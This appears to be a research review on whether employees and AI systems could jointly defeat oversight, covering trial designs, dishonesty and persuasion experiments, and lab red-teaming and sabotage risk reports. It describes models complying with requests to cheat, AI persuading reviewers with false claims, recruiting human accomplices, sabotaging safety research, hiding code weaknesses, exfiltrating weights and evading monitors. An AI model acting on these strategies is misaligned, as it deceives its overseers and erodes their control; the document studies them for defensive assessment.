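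The reviewers would also need many honest plans to check. If every plan contained a violation, they would soon learn to reject them all, and the trial would greatly overstate how well review works. The honest plans also show how many false accusations the company would have to tolerate. Each team should get the same time and number of attempts as a person or model working alone, since otherwise a higher success rate might only reflect extra effort.

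Suppose that the person alone succeeds unnoticed 4 per cent of the time and the model alone 3 per cent. If both made separate attempts without affecting each other, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (0.96 × 0.97) = 0.0688

or about 6.9 per cent. If teams actually succeed 15 per cent of the time, cooperation has added about 8 percentage points that separate tests would have missed.

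This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 7 per cent, and would be lower if the person and the model tended to succeed against the same inattentive reviewers. The exception is when one attempt makes the other easier, for example by distracting the reviewers. The trial should count this as joint action.

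The extra 8 points could arise because success requires both completing the task and avoiding notice.

| Condition | Completes the task | Goes unnoticed, if completed | Succeeds unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Model alone | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Both together | 60% | 25% | 15% |

In this invented case, the person usually fails at the work and the model usually gets caught. A team that only combined the model's skill with the person's discretion would succeed 12 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.20). The remaining 3 points would come from the pair being slightly more discreet than the person alone. Barrett and colleagues' worry about relying on a model's lack of stealth applies here.

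*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also proposes a "synergy ratio", which divides the team's performance by that of its better member. Here the ratio is 15 ÷ 4, or 3.75. But two separate attempts without any cooperation would give 6.9 ÷ 4, or about 1.7. When successes are this rare, a ratio above 1 is weak evidence of cooperation, and the 6.9 per cent prediction is a better baseline.

The security trial shows why the AI also needs to be tested alone many times. People alone reached the internal network 15 per cent of the time, and people with AI reached it 65 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together made progress that neither could easily have made alone. If the agent's true success rate alone were zero, cooperation would have added 50 percentage points. But if the agent could succeed alone 59 per cent of the time, a person and an agent working separately would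 have a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeded. One failed solo run would not rule this out, because such an agent would fail 41 per cent of the time. The records of testers redirecting the agent make cooperation the likelier explanation, but twenty or more solo runs would have been much stronger evidence and would not have required more volunteers.

The researchers could also vary who receives the private request about the hotel. Giving it only to the person creates a guided insider, and giving it only to the model tests whether the person becomes an unwitting accomplice. If both receive it, the person is a willing accomplice, and if neither does, any violations come from carelessness. The versions with a misaligned model would be less realistic than the one with a guided insider, because a model that follows a researcher's secret instruction may behave differently from one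 that acquired a hidden aim in training.

### Cost, ethics and results that go out of date

Such a trial needs many attempts because successes are rare. With 100 attempts in each condition, the margin of error on the 8-point effect would be about 9 points, so the researchers could not rule out that cooperation added nothing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. Model runs are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but to meet that standard the trial would also need about 320 attempts by people alone and another 320 by teams. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants.

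The number of attempts needed also depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers will accept. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect that isn't there, because missing a real danger would be worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the limit for new claims at 0.5 per cent, which would raise the number from 320 to about 490. For a first trial of hybrid teams, the looser limit seems more sensible, since a false alarm would mainly lead to a second trial.

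Researchers can reduce the cost by asking each participant to prepare several travel plans. At five plans each, 640 attempts would need about 130 people, or somewhat more because one person's plans tend to resemble each other. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested sharing tasks between organisations and using AI agents to find flaws in a trial's design before paying any volunteers. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, argues that simple comparisons of people with and without AI can be cheap and still useful.

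A more radical reply is to stop aiming for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred. Such detail would help here, because watching ten teams might reveal something a success rate would not show, such as that the human always writes the covering note to the reviewers. But a safety case that sets a numerical limit on risk, as RobotCorp's does, needs an estimate of how often teams succeed, and ten teams are too few to provide one.

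One ethical objection is that a trial that rewards people for getting past reviewers gives them practice at it. A detailed publication could also pass on the methods that worked. Researchers can limit the first risk by using a fictional task, and the second by publishing success rates while restricting access to the details. The unwitting-accomplice version also requires deception, because participants must not know that the model has a secret instruction. Researchers would need to get participants' consent beforehand to a study that may mislead them, and tell them the truth afterwards.

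Making the task harmless also makes it less realistic, since someone who slips a hotel into a travel plan risks losing a bonus rather than going to prison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes scoring tasks on features such as difficulty and detectability, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. It suggests that results on the first task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other, which could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained. Nobody can test whether the results predict a real crime, so a travel-plan trial would be better for comparing review arrangements than for estimating the chance of an actual attack.

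The hardest objection to answer is that models change faster than researchers can test them. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and newer models were available by the time its results appeared in February 2026. New models also came out during the trial, so participants did not all have the same help throughout. Researchers can ask developers to keep a fixed version available, which prevents changes during a trial, but the results still go out of date.

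*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using data from past trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running new trials only when the prediction is worrying. This could work for ordinary uplift but is riskier for hybrid teams, because most benchmarks test the model alone, and solo performance by definition does not predict the joint effect. Rodriguez and colleagues' method may be more promising. They used the records of an old trial to find the models' mistakes, then compared them with what newer models do. This takes few resources, but it cannot show how a participant would have responded to better advice.

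A comparison group working without AI no longer gives a fair baseline if its members have lost the habit of working unaided, or if it leaves out the tasks where AI helps most. *Cyborg evals*, another online post, quotes a February 2026 report from the AI evaluator METR, in which 30 to 50 per cent of software developers said they were holding back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. The post proposes comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. This is probably the more useful comparison for an employer whose staff already work with AI all day, because it shows how much an upgrade would add to what an insider can do. Researchers would still need the solo conditions to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of better cooperation.

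## Experiments on dishonesty and persuasion between people and AI

Employees who help to defeat oversight act without permission, unlike volunteers in uplift trials, who do tasks that researchers set them. Many employees would refuse to help, however capable an AI system made them. Researchers have studied willingness to cheat mostly through games in which a lie earns a small sum, and AI's influence on people mostly through conversations in which the AI tries to change someone's mind.

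### Asking a machine to cheat

In the most common cheating game, a participant rolls a die, reports the result and earns more for a higher number. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten rolls and paid them one US cent per point. An honest player could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes would get 60, a gain of about 25 cents.

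Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and differed in how they instructed it.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks a set of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
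| A machine with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how cheating affects people's view of themselves. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone leave the lie to the machine instead of spelling it out in a rule that turns a two into a six. Some participants may not have realised that the dial would produce false reports, although the result held when the researchers changed the labels. An employee who tells an agent to get a payment approved by Friday, and doesn't ask how, falls somewhere between a careless operator and a willing accomplice, and may likewise avoid thinking about any lie the agent tells.

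Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, so a third experiment had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a later game about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare slightly less of the income on average (83 per cent) than they told humans to declare (85 per cent).

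Humans and machines differed much more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

About 15 in every 100 instructions in the die game asked for full cheating. At these rates of compliance, human agents would carry out four to six of those 15, and the models about 14. Replacing human agents with the models would therefore more than double completed cheating, even if no one became more willing to ask for it. Employers would probably also receive fewer reports of misconduct, because a human who refuses a request may report it.

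The researchers also tested warnings in the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a direct ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Relying on such a ban would be awkward for an employer, who would have to foresee each kind of cheating and make sure that someone other than the dishonest user added the ban.

The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are several generations old, so the 95 per cent figure may not hold for current models, whose safety training may be better. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings, so newer models are not necessarily harder to recruit. Users may also seek out the most compliant model. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its past reports, people preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully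 dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### Dishonest advice and cheating in pairs

An AI system can also suggest the cheating. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave people a short text of advice before they rolled a die in private and reported the result. Some of the advice encouraged honesty and some encouraged lying. Either another participant or GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, had written it. Reports were worth between £0.50 and £3, but the researchers paid only one participant in ten.

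Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.99 on average, which means some of them lied. Advice to be dishonest raised the average to 4.60 when it came from the AI model and 4.59 when it came from a person. Telling readers that an AI model had written the advice made no difference (4.62). Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whoever wrote it.

The share of participants who reported a six gives a rough idea of how many people the advice changed. A fair die lands on six about 17 per cent of the time. Without advice, 21 per cent of participants reported a six, and after dishonest AI advice 32 per cent did. If everyone who rolled a six reported it truthfully, about 5 per cent of those who rolled another number falsely claimed a six without advice, and about 19 per cent did so after reading the AI's advice.

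This is good evidence that people don't discount dishonest advice because a machine wrote it. It is weaker evidence of how persuasive AI can be, because the researchers deliberately made the human and AI advice comparable, using the same quality checks and 20 texts of each type. A current model that could answer a reader's doubts might be more persuasive than GPT-J. On the other hand, the readers stood to gain from following the dishonest advice and may have welcomed an excuse to lie. Those who read it rated lying as more common and more acceptable than readers of honest advice did.

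People who cheat together are also motivated by loyalty to each other. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with a two-player version of the die game. The first player rolls in private and reports the result, and telling the truth can conflict with cooperating with the second player. This is closer to a workplace, where an employee may lie mainly to protect a colleague. But both players were people, and the AI model, GPT-2, only supplied advice.

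These games don't show whether a person would feel the same loyalty to an AI partner. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their own games exclude collusion, and they leave human-machine teams to future research. A simple next step would be to make an AI agent the second player and see whether people lie as often for its benefit as they do for a person's.

### Open and covert persuasion

People follow dishonest advice partly because they can gain money by doing so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change people's minds when they have nothing to gain. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

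The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

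That result suggests the AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 with the limits on length and speed. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

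The researchers then tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity, but they had to type and might have done better in person.

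Neither effect lasted well. At follow-up, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, the charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI system that had talked someone into helping would therefore probably have to use that help soon or keep persuading them.

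Covert persuasion seems to be difficult to sustain. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

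Part of the reason is that the covert chatbots had few opportunities to raise the subject. They did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered it. But lack of exposure doesn't explain everything, because users whose conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument, and a typical covert conversation contained only about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

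Users with the covert chatbots were slightly more likely to describe them as biased or trying to persuade, and less willing to keep using them. The open conversation was the most effective method, but it was also by far the easiest to detect.

### What this means for recruiting an accomplice

The average effect of persuasion matters in an election, but an AI system may need only one accomplice. Suppose again that a model works with 1,000 employees and that one in a thousand would knowingly help with a serious crime. Suppose also that willingness to help follows a bell curve, and that persuasion shifts this willingness as much as it shifted opinions about basic income in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

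| Persuasion | Willing employees per 1,000 | Chance of at least one among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 63% |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1.1 | 67% |
| One open conversation with each employee | 3.2 | 96% |

The covert approach adds very few potential accomplices. The open approach triples their number, but the system would have to argue for a crime to all 1,000 employees. If one in a hundred reported it, the security team would receive ten reports. A system that first worked out whom to approach would face much less risk of being reported, but neither persuasion experiment tested this kind of targeting.

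The bell curve also overestimates the persuader's likely success, because opinions about basic income are easy to change. Velez and colleagues chose the topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Most employees, however, have a firm view about committing crimes at work.

A workplace may, however, give an AI more openings for covert persuasion than a general chatbot gets. The chatbots had to wait for someone to mention money or jobs, while an AI agent that submits work for approval has a reason to discuss that approval every day. But an employer can read those conversations, and Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

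The donation experiment is closer to recruitment because people had to do something. But the most they could lose was a £1 bonus, the money went to a well-known charity, and the researchers had openly invited them to give it. Nobody had told them not to donate, and they had no reason to report the request. An employee asked to break a security rule may lose their job for doing so, knows that the employer forbids it, and can ask a colleague before agreeing.

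Much of the AI's advantage over the fundraisers also came from larger gifts. Among people who gave something, those who had talked to the AI gave about 13 pence more. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the fundraisers did. For recruitment, this share matters more than the size of the gifts, because the difficult part is persuading someone who would otherwise refuse.

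Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the charity, they instead focused on what each donation would achieve. An AI system that is good at changing opinions is therefore not necessarily good at getting people to act.

These objections are much weaker for an unwitting accomplice, who doesn't have to decide to break a rule. A reviewer who becomes convinced that a dangerous change is safe will approve it in good faith. The policy experiments measured this kind of shift in opinion, and here it has to last only until the reviewer approves the change. The finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones is particularly worrying in this case.

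Reviewers usually know their subject better than the public knows government policy, and can check a claim against the code. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the policy, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Employers could limit the length of an agent's explanations, since the AI lost its advantage when it had to write like a person. RobotCorp's plan to have reviewers look at each change before reading the agent's explanation seems sensible for the same reason.

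### A robot at a locked door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would ignore a security rule at a machine's request. A small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, asked passers-by outside locked student residences at Harvard to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit people without access, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

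Three of 16 people who were alone let the robot in (19 per cent). When it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 did (76 per cent). The samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly range from 7 to 43 per cent without the cookies and from 55 to 89 per cent with them, but a believable reason clearly made a large difference. The robot did not have to argue with anyone, which again suggests that deceiving people is easier than persuading them to do wrong.

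Ten of 14 groups admitted the robot without the cookies, compared with three of 16 individuals. This is a bad sign for any safeguard that relies on a second person to object, although friends on their way home, unlike reviewers, have no duty to check. Harvard's engineering school reported that only one person had stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter.

Some people helped despite their suspicions. Of the 15 individuals and groups who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, 13 had helped it. Some may have thought of this only during the interview afterwards, and others may have been joking. But it would be unwise to assume that an employee who has doubts will act on them.

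The experiment did not compare the robot with a human stranger at the same doors. Booth and colleagues mention an American test from 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may simply be reluctant to refuse entry to anyone who asks politely, in which case an AI system benefits from people's ordinary good manners and doesn't need to be unusually persuasive.

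### Whether people say they would help an AI system

No published survey or experiment seems to have asked people whether they would help an AI system against its operator's wishes. Some surveys have asked related questions, mostly about whether AI systems might have feelings.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest, because it asked AI researchers to imagine being insiders at a technology company ten years from now who come to believe that its largest AI model has subjective experience. The survey then asked whether they would "support or oppose this project", on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Different respondents read versions with safeguards, without safeguards or with no mention of them.

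About 56 per cent of the researchers who read the version without safeguards opposed the project, compared with 18 per cent of those who read the version with safeguards and 20 per cent of those whose question did not mention safeguards. Many people with the skills to help an AI system therefore say they could come to oppose their employer's treatment of it. But opposing a project could mean raising the matter with a manager or resigning, and the survey had no question about whether anyone would secretly help the model.

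Public surveys have a similar limitation. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which measures moral concern for AI among American adults. In the 2024 edition, 17 per cent of a nationally representative sample believed that sentient AI already exists (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The survey also measures support for activism on behalf of sentient AI, but a person can campaign for better treatment of AI without breaking an employer's rules.

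Pauketat and colleagues compared that sample with one from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The Prolific participants were more familiar with AI but showed less moral concern for it, and the gap remained after adjusting for age, politics and similar differences. Both the advice experiment and the debate experiment recruited from Prolific. If sympathy makes people more willing to help an AI system, Prolific participants may be less willing to help one than the general public.

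People do help AI systems that ask for something harmless. In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025), an AI agent chatted with participants, thanked them and then asked for their opinions on a messaging app. The study tested whether helping made people feel better, and helping broke no rule.

A more useful survey would ask about a specific request, such as an AI system at work that has made a mistake and asks the respondent not to tell the team that runs it. Respondents could agree, refuse, or refuse and report the request. Others would get the same question about a human colleague, since many people would cover for a friend. People may not know how they would behave, but the difference between the two versions would show whether they are more suspicious of the request when it comes from an AI system.

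### Small stakes and real penalties

Cheating at dice for a few cents predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite studies that link it to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, and Leib and colleagues add unexplained absence from work. People's behaviour in tax games also matches that of real taxpayers reasonably well. These are mostly common offences with fairly mild penalties, so they don't show that the games predict sabotage or the theft of a company's secrets.

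The percentages almost certainly do not apply to serious crime. About 85 per cent of people used the dial to ask for some dishonesty, but they risked nothing by doing so. Real fraudsters can lose their jobs or go to prison, which should discourage them, but they also stand to gain far more money, which should tempt them. No experiment with stakes of a few cents can show which matters more.

The differences between conditions are more likely to carry over. Vague instructions made cheating more common when people risked only their view of themselves. They could be even more attractive to someone who may have to convince a court that they never asked the machine to commit fraud. But Köbis and colleagues note that instructing a machine may leave more evidence than asking a person. An employee who knows that the company keeps every instruction may prefer not to put anything in writing, whether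 to a human or a machine.

Penalties mainly deter the person, so a model's willingness to help depends more on its training. The models in the delegation experiments refused more often in the tax game than in the die game, perhaps because they recognised tax evasion as a real offence. Developers also put most of their effort into preventing serious harm, so a model that will misreport a die roll may well refuse to help steal trade secrets.

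Laboratory experiments on cheating are probably the best guide to small failures of oversight. A reviewer who approves an agent's work after a quick glance saves a few minutes, is unlikely to be punished, and can call it an honest mistake. This is much more like misreporting a die roll in an experiment than robbing an employer. But where a safety case depends on careful review, it could matter as much as more serious misconduct.

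Severe penalties can make such failures worse. They discourage a first wrong step, but they also give anyone who has already taken one a reason to hide it. A reviewer who approves an agent's change without reading it and later learns it was dangerous may keep quiet to protect their job. An employer who wants to hear about such mistakes should probably treat people who report them promptly more leniently than people caught by an audit.

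## Red-teaming and outside assessment in practice

To test whether its reviewers would catch an employee and an AI system working together, a company can stage an attack on itself or let outsiders examine its defences. These tests are more direct than games with dice and donations, which cannot show how a particular company's reviewers would perform. AI companies now use both methods, but they usually treat either a person or a model as the adversary, rather than both working together.

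### Who plays the adversary

In the most familiar kind of AI red-teaming, people try to make a model do something it should refuse. They may be employees, contractors or members of an outside organisation, and they often have little more access than an ordinary user. The person plays the attacker, and the model is the safeguard being tested.

Tests of a model's conduct reverse this. The testers put the model in an invented situation where it has a reason or an opportunity to misbehave, and record what it does. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage (*Scheming research* page). It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. The people in such scenarios are usually honest supervisors or victims.

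A person can also play the part of a hostile model. The evaluator METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and he or she found several new vulnerabilities. A skilled person may find weaknesses that current models would miss but future models might exploit. But a test of monitoring alone doesn't cover cases where the person reading the alerts doesn't want to act on them.

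| Exercise | Adversary | The adversary succeeds if | Usually trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a model's refusals | A person | The model gives forbidden help | The developer's staff |
| Test of a model's conduct | The model | It does something harmful, sometimes without being noticed | The people around the model |
| Attack on monitoring | A person playing a model | A forbidden action escapes detection | The people who respond to alerts |

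Running several of these tests on one model is not the same as running a joint test. VentureBeat reported that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) and for conduct in simulated high-stakes situations. A model could do well on both and still help an employee evade oversight if the employee's request looked like ordinary work.

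The results also depend on what the testers get to see. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them apply their own methods. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final release candidates. Early access gives the developer time to act on a finding, but testers don't learn from it how employees use the model or who approves its work. An insider would know both, so a red team that doesn't will probably underestimate what an insider could do.

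### Eight ways a model might commit sabotage

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, is an example of how a company decides which threats to assess. The report concludes that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. It analyzes eight pathways, which are intermediate events that could make a catastrophe more likely. METR assessed each pathway in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

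Anthropic excludes threats in which intentional harmful actions by people play a central role. This rules out most willing accomplices, but not people whom the model deceives.

| Pathway | People in Anthropic's analysis | Is a human helper considered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Researchers who take part in the work and review it | No |
| 2. Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Staff whom the model persuades that suspicious signs are normal | Yes, an unwitting one |
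| 3. Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Engineers who receive a harmless explanation for suspicious code | Yes, an unwitting one |
| 4. Corrupting the training data of later models | Staff who spot-check the data | No |
| 5. Copying model weights to an outside server and running there | Criminals who might then steal the weights | No, the criminals come later |
| 6. Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Staff who might notice the computing power it uses | No |
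| 7. Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Operators who might notice | No |
| 8. Steering decisions in major governments | Officials who rely on the model, and adversaries who plant a hidden behaviour in it | In part |

The clearest gap is in the fifth pathway, where Anthropic discusses only a model that copies its weights without human help. Shah and colleagues' example of a joint threat was a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it do this. One of Anthropic's reasons for expecting little harm is that the model would struggle to pay for computing power after leaving, but a human partner could pay for it. However, Anthropic gave that reason little weight and relied more on the chance of catching the model during the attempt.

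The eighth pathway comes closest to a secret loyalty. Anthropic accepted that it could not fully rule out an adversary planting a hidden behaviour in a model that a government then uses, partly because it saw little of how governments used its models. It had seen no successful example of this and thought success unlikely.

The exclusion also has the same problem as RobotCorp's dominant-cause rule, because analysts could disagree about whether an engineer who knowingly approves one dangerous change for the model plays a central role.

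Several of the general arguments for low risk are also weaker when the model has human help. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was poor at carrying out complex, long-term plans. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job, and it succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. Either way, the test measured what the model could do without a human partner.

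Anthropic considers the possibility that a competent adversary who had corrupted the training data could leave the model detailed instructions, which might make it better at getting past safeguards. Anthropic argues that the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the adversary had not foreseen. That is a fair reply if the adversary acted months earlier and then left, but it is much less convincing for an employee who works with the model every day and can revise the instructions as things change.

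Anthropic also expected the model to have no higher security permissions than a single insider. METR at first objected that a model probably has many more places to look for weaknesses than any one employee, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic revised its report. If an employee is helping the model, the safeguards have to work even when the two combine their permissions.

Some of the safeguards depend on honest staff. Anthropic relies on employees to report odd behaviour and to review code before it enters shared systems. It admits that it put only modest effort into checking how reliable those reports are, and an accomplice would not report the model. But Anthropic argues that if a harmful plan spread to hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, at least one employee would probably notice it. This argument holds up much better, since one accomplice can't keep everyone else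 from noticing.

Anthropic did collect some evidence about how Opus 4.6 treats malicious people. Its audit found that the model cooperated with harmful requests about as rarely as the best recent models. But in tests where it operated a computer through its screen, it sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help with serious crimes, including efforts towards chemical weapons. Anthropic also found that the model's reasoning about being tested mainly affected its willingness to cooperate with misuse. These results matter for a guided insider. Anthropic concluded that such failures were unlikely to contribute to any of the eight pathways, but that conclusion depends on leaving malicious people out.

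A malicious employee may also have access to a more compliant model than the public does. In a broader risk report from the same month, Anthropic separately assessed the alignment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. These versions have legitimate uses, such as research on dangerous requests, but any test of a guided insider should use the most compliant model the insider could access.

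METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It fully agreed about five of the pathways and mostly agreed about the first, fourth and eighth, where it thought Anthropic relied too heavily on the alignment audit. Its main objections were that the model might have recognised that it was being tested and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. None of the disagreements METR listed was about accomplices. However, METR recommended red-teaming the review of code changes, and that exercise could easily include a dishonest reviewer.

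### Testers who start with an insider's access

Banks have long used red teams that begin with some of an insider's advantages. The Bank of England launched its CBEST scheme in 2014, and the European Central Bank and national central banks in the EU followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. In both, specialists first study who is likely to attack a particular bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems, usually over several weeks.

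Only a small control team at the bank knows about the exercise, so it tests how the staff who defend the systems respond as well as whether the software works. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access it failed to obtain itself. A scenario can also start from the position of a malicious employee. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the exercise together.

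A leg-up, such as an employee's account, lets a red team continue an exercise when it can't break in from outside, but it changes what the result means. If a red team with such an account reaches its target in six tests out of ten, the 60 per cent is the chance of success for someone who already has an account and wants to do harm. The bank has to estimate separately the chance that such an employee exists.

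Central banks designed these schemes around human attackers, who may use AI as a tool. The schemes do not normally treat a bank's own AI agent as a possible attacker. But the control team could fairly easily include such an agent by giving a tester an employee's account and an agent instructed to help. The defenders would then face a person and a model that both have legitimate access, without knowing that either was part of a test.

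### Assessors inside AI companies

Until recently, outside reviewers of AI companies worked mostly from documents the companies gave them. For its March 2026 review, METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review and of METR's October review of a later report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The October reviewers worked only from the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

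Reviewers who work this way can find weak arguments, but they are unlikely to find an employee who approves a model's work without reading it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement on 15 October, which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

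OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. These organisations have narrower access, and each assesses a different subject.

| Company | Assessor | Subject | A limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI must attest to what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
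| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six assessors working at OpenAI for four months to examine its models and the tools for testing and monitoring them. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The assessors can talk to employees as sources of information about models, but none of the four questions covers whether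 an employee might help a model with subversion.

The terms would also make it hard to publish such a finding. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes conditions that bar Apollo Research from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a colleague approves everything an agent submits, Apollo Research would need supporting records or OpenAI's attestation to publish this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

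Some caution is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken, a published accusation could ruin an innocent person's career, and experts in AI models are not necessarily good at investigating people. But assessors could examine review practices without accusing anyone, for example by checking how long reviewers spend on each change.

Anthropic's arrangement allows more room for this, because the company committed to outside assessment of its "models and safety practices". Safety practices could reasonably include how employees review a model's work, though METR would still have to decide to look at that.

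Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Its staff will spend six weeks with a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can't publish results about internal-only models, although the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction matters for insider risk because the public will learn least about the models that only employees can use.

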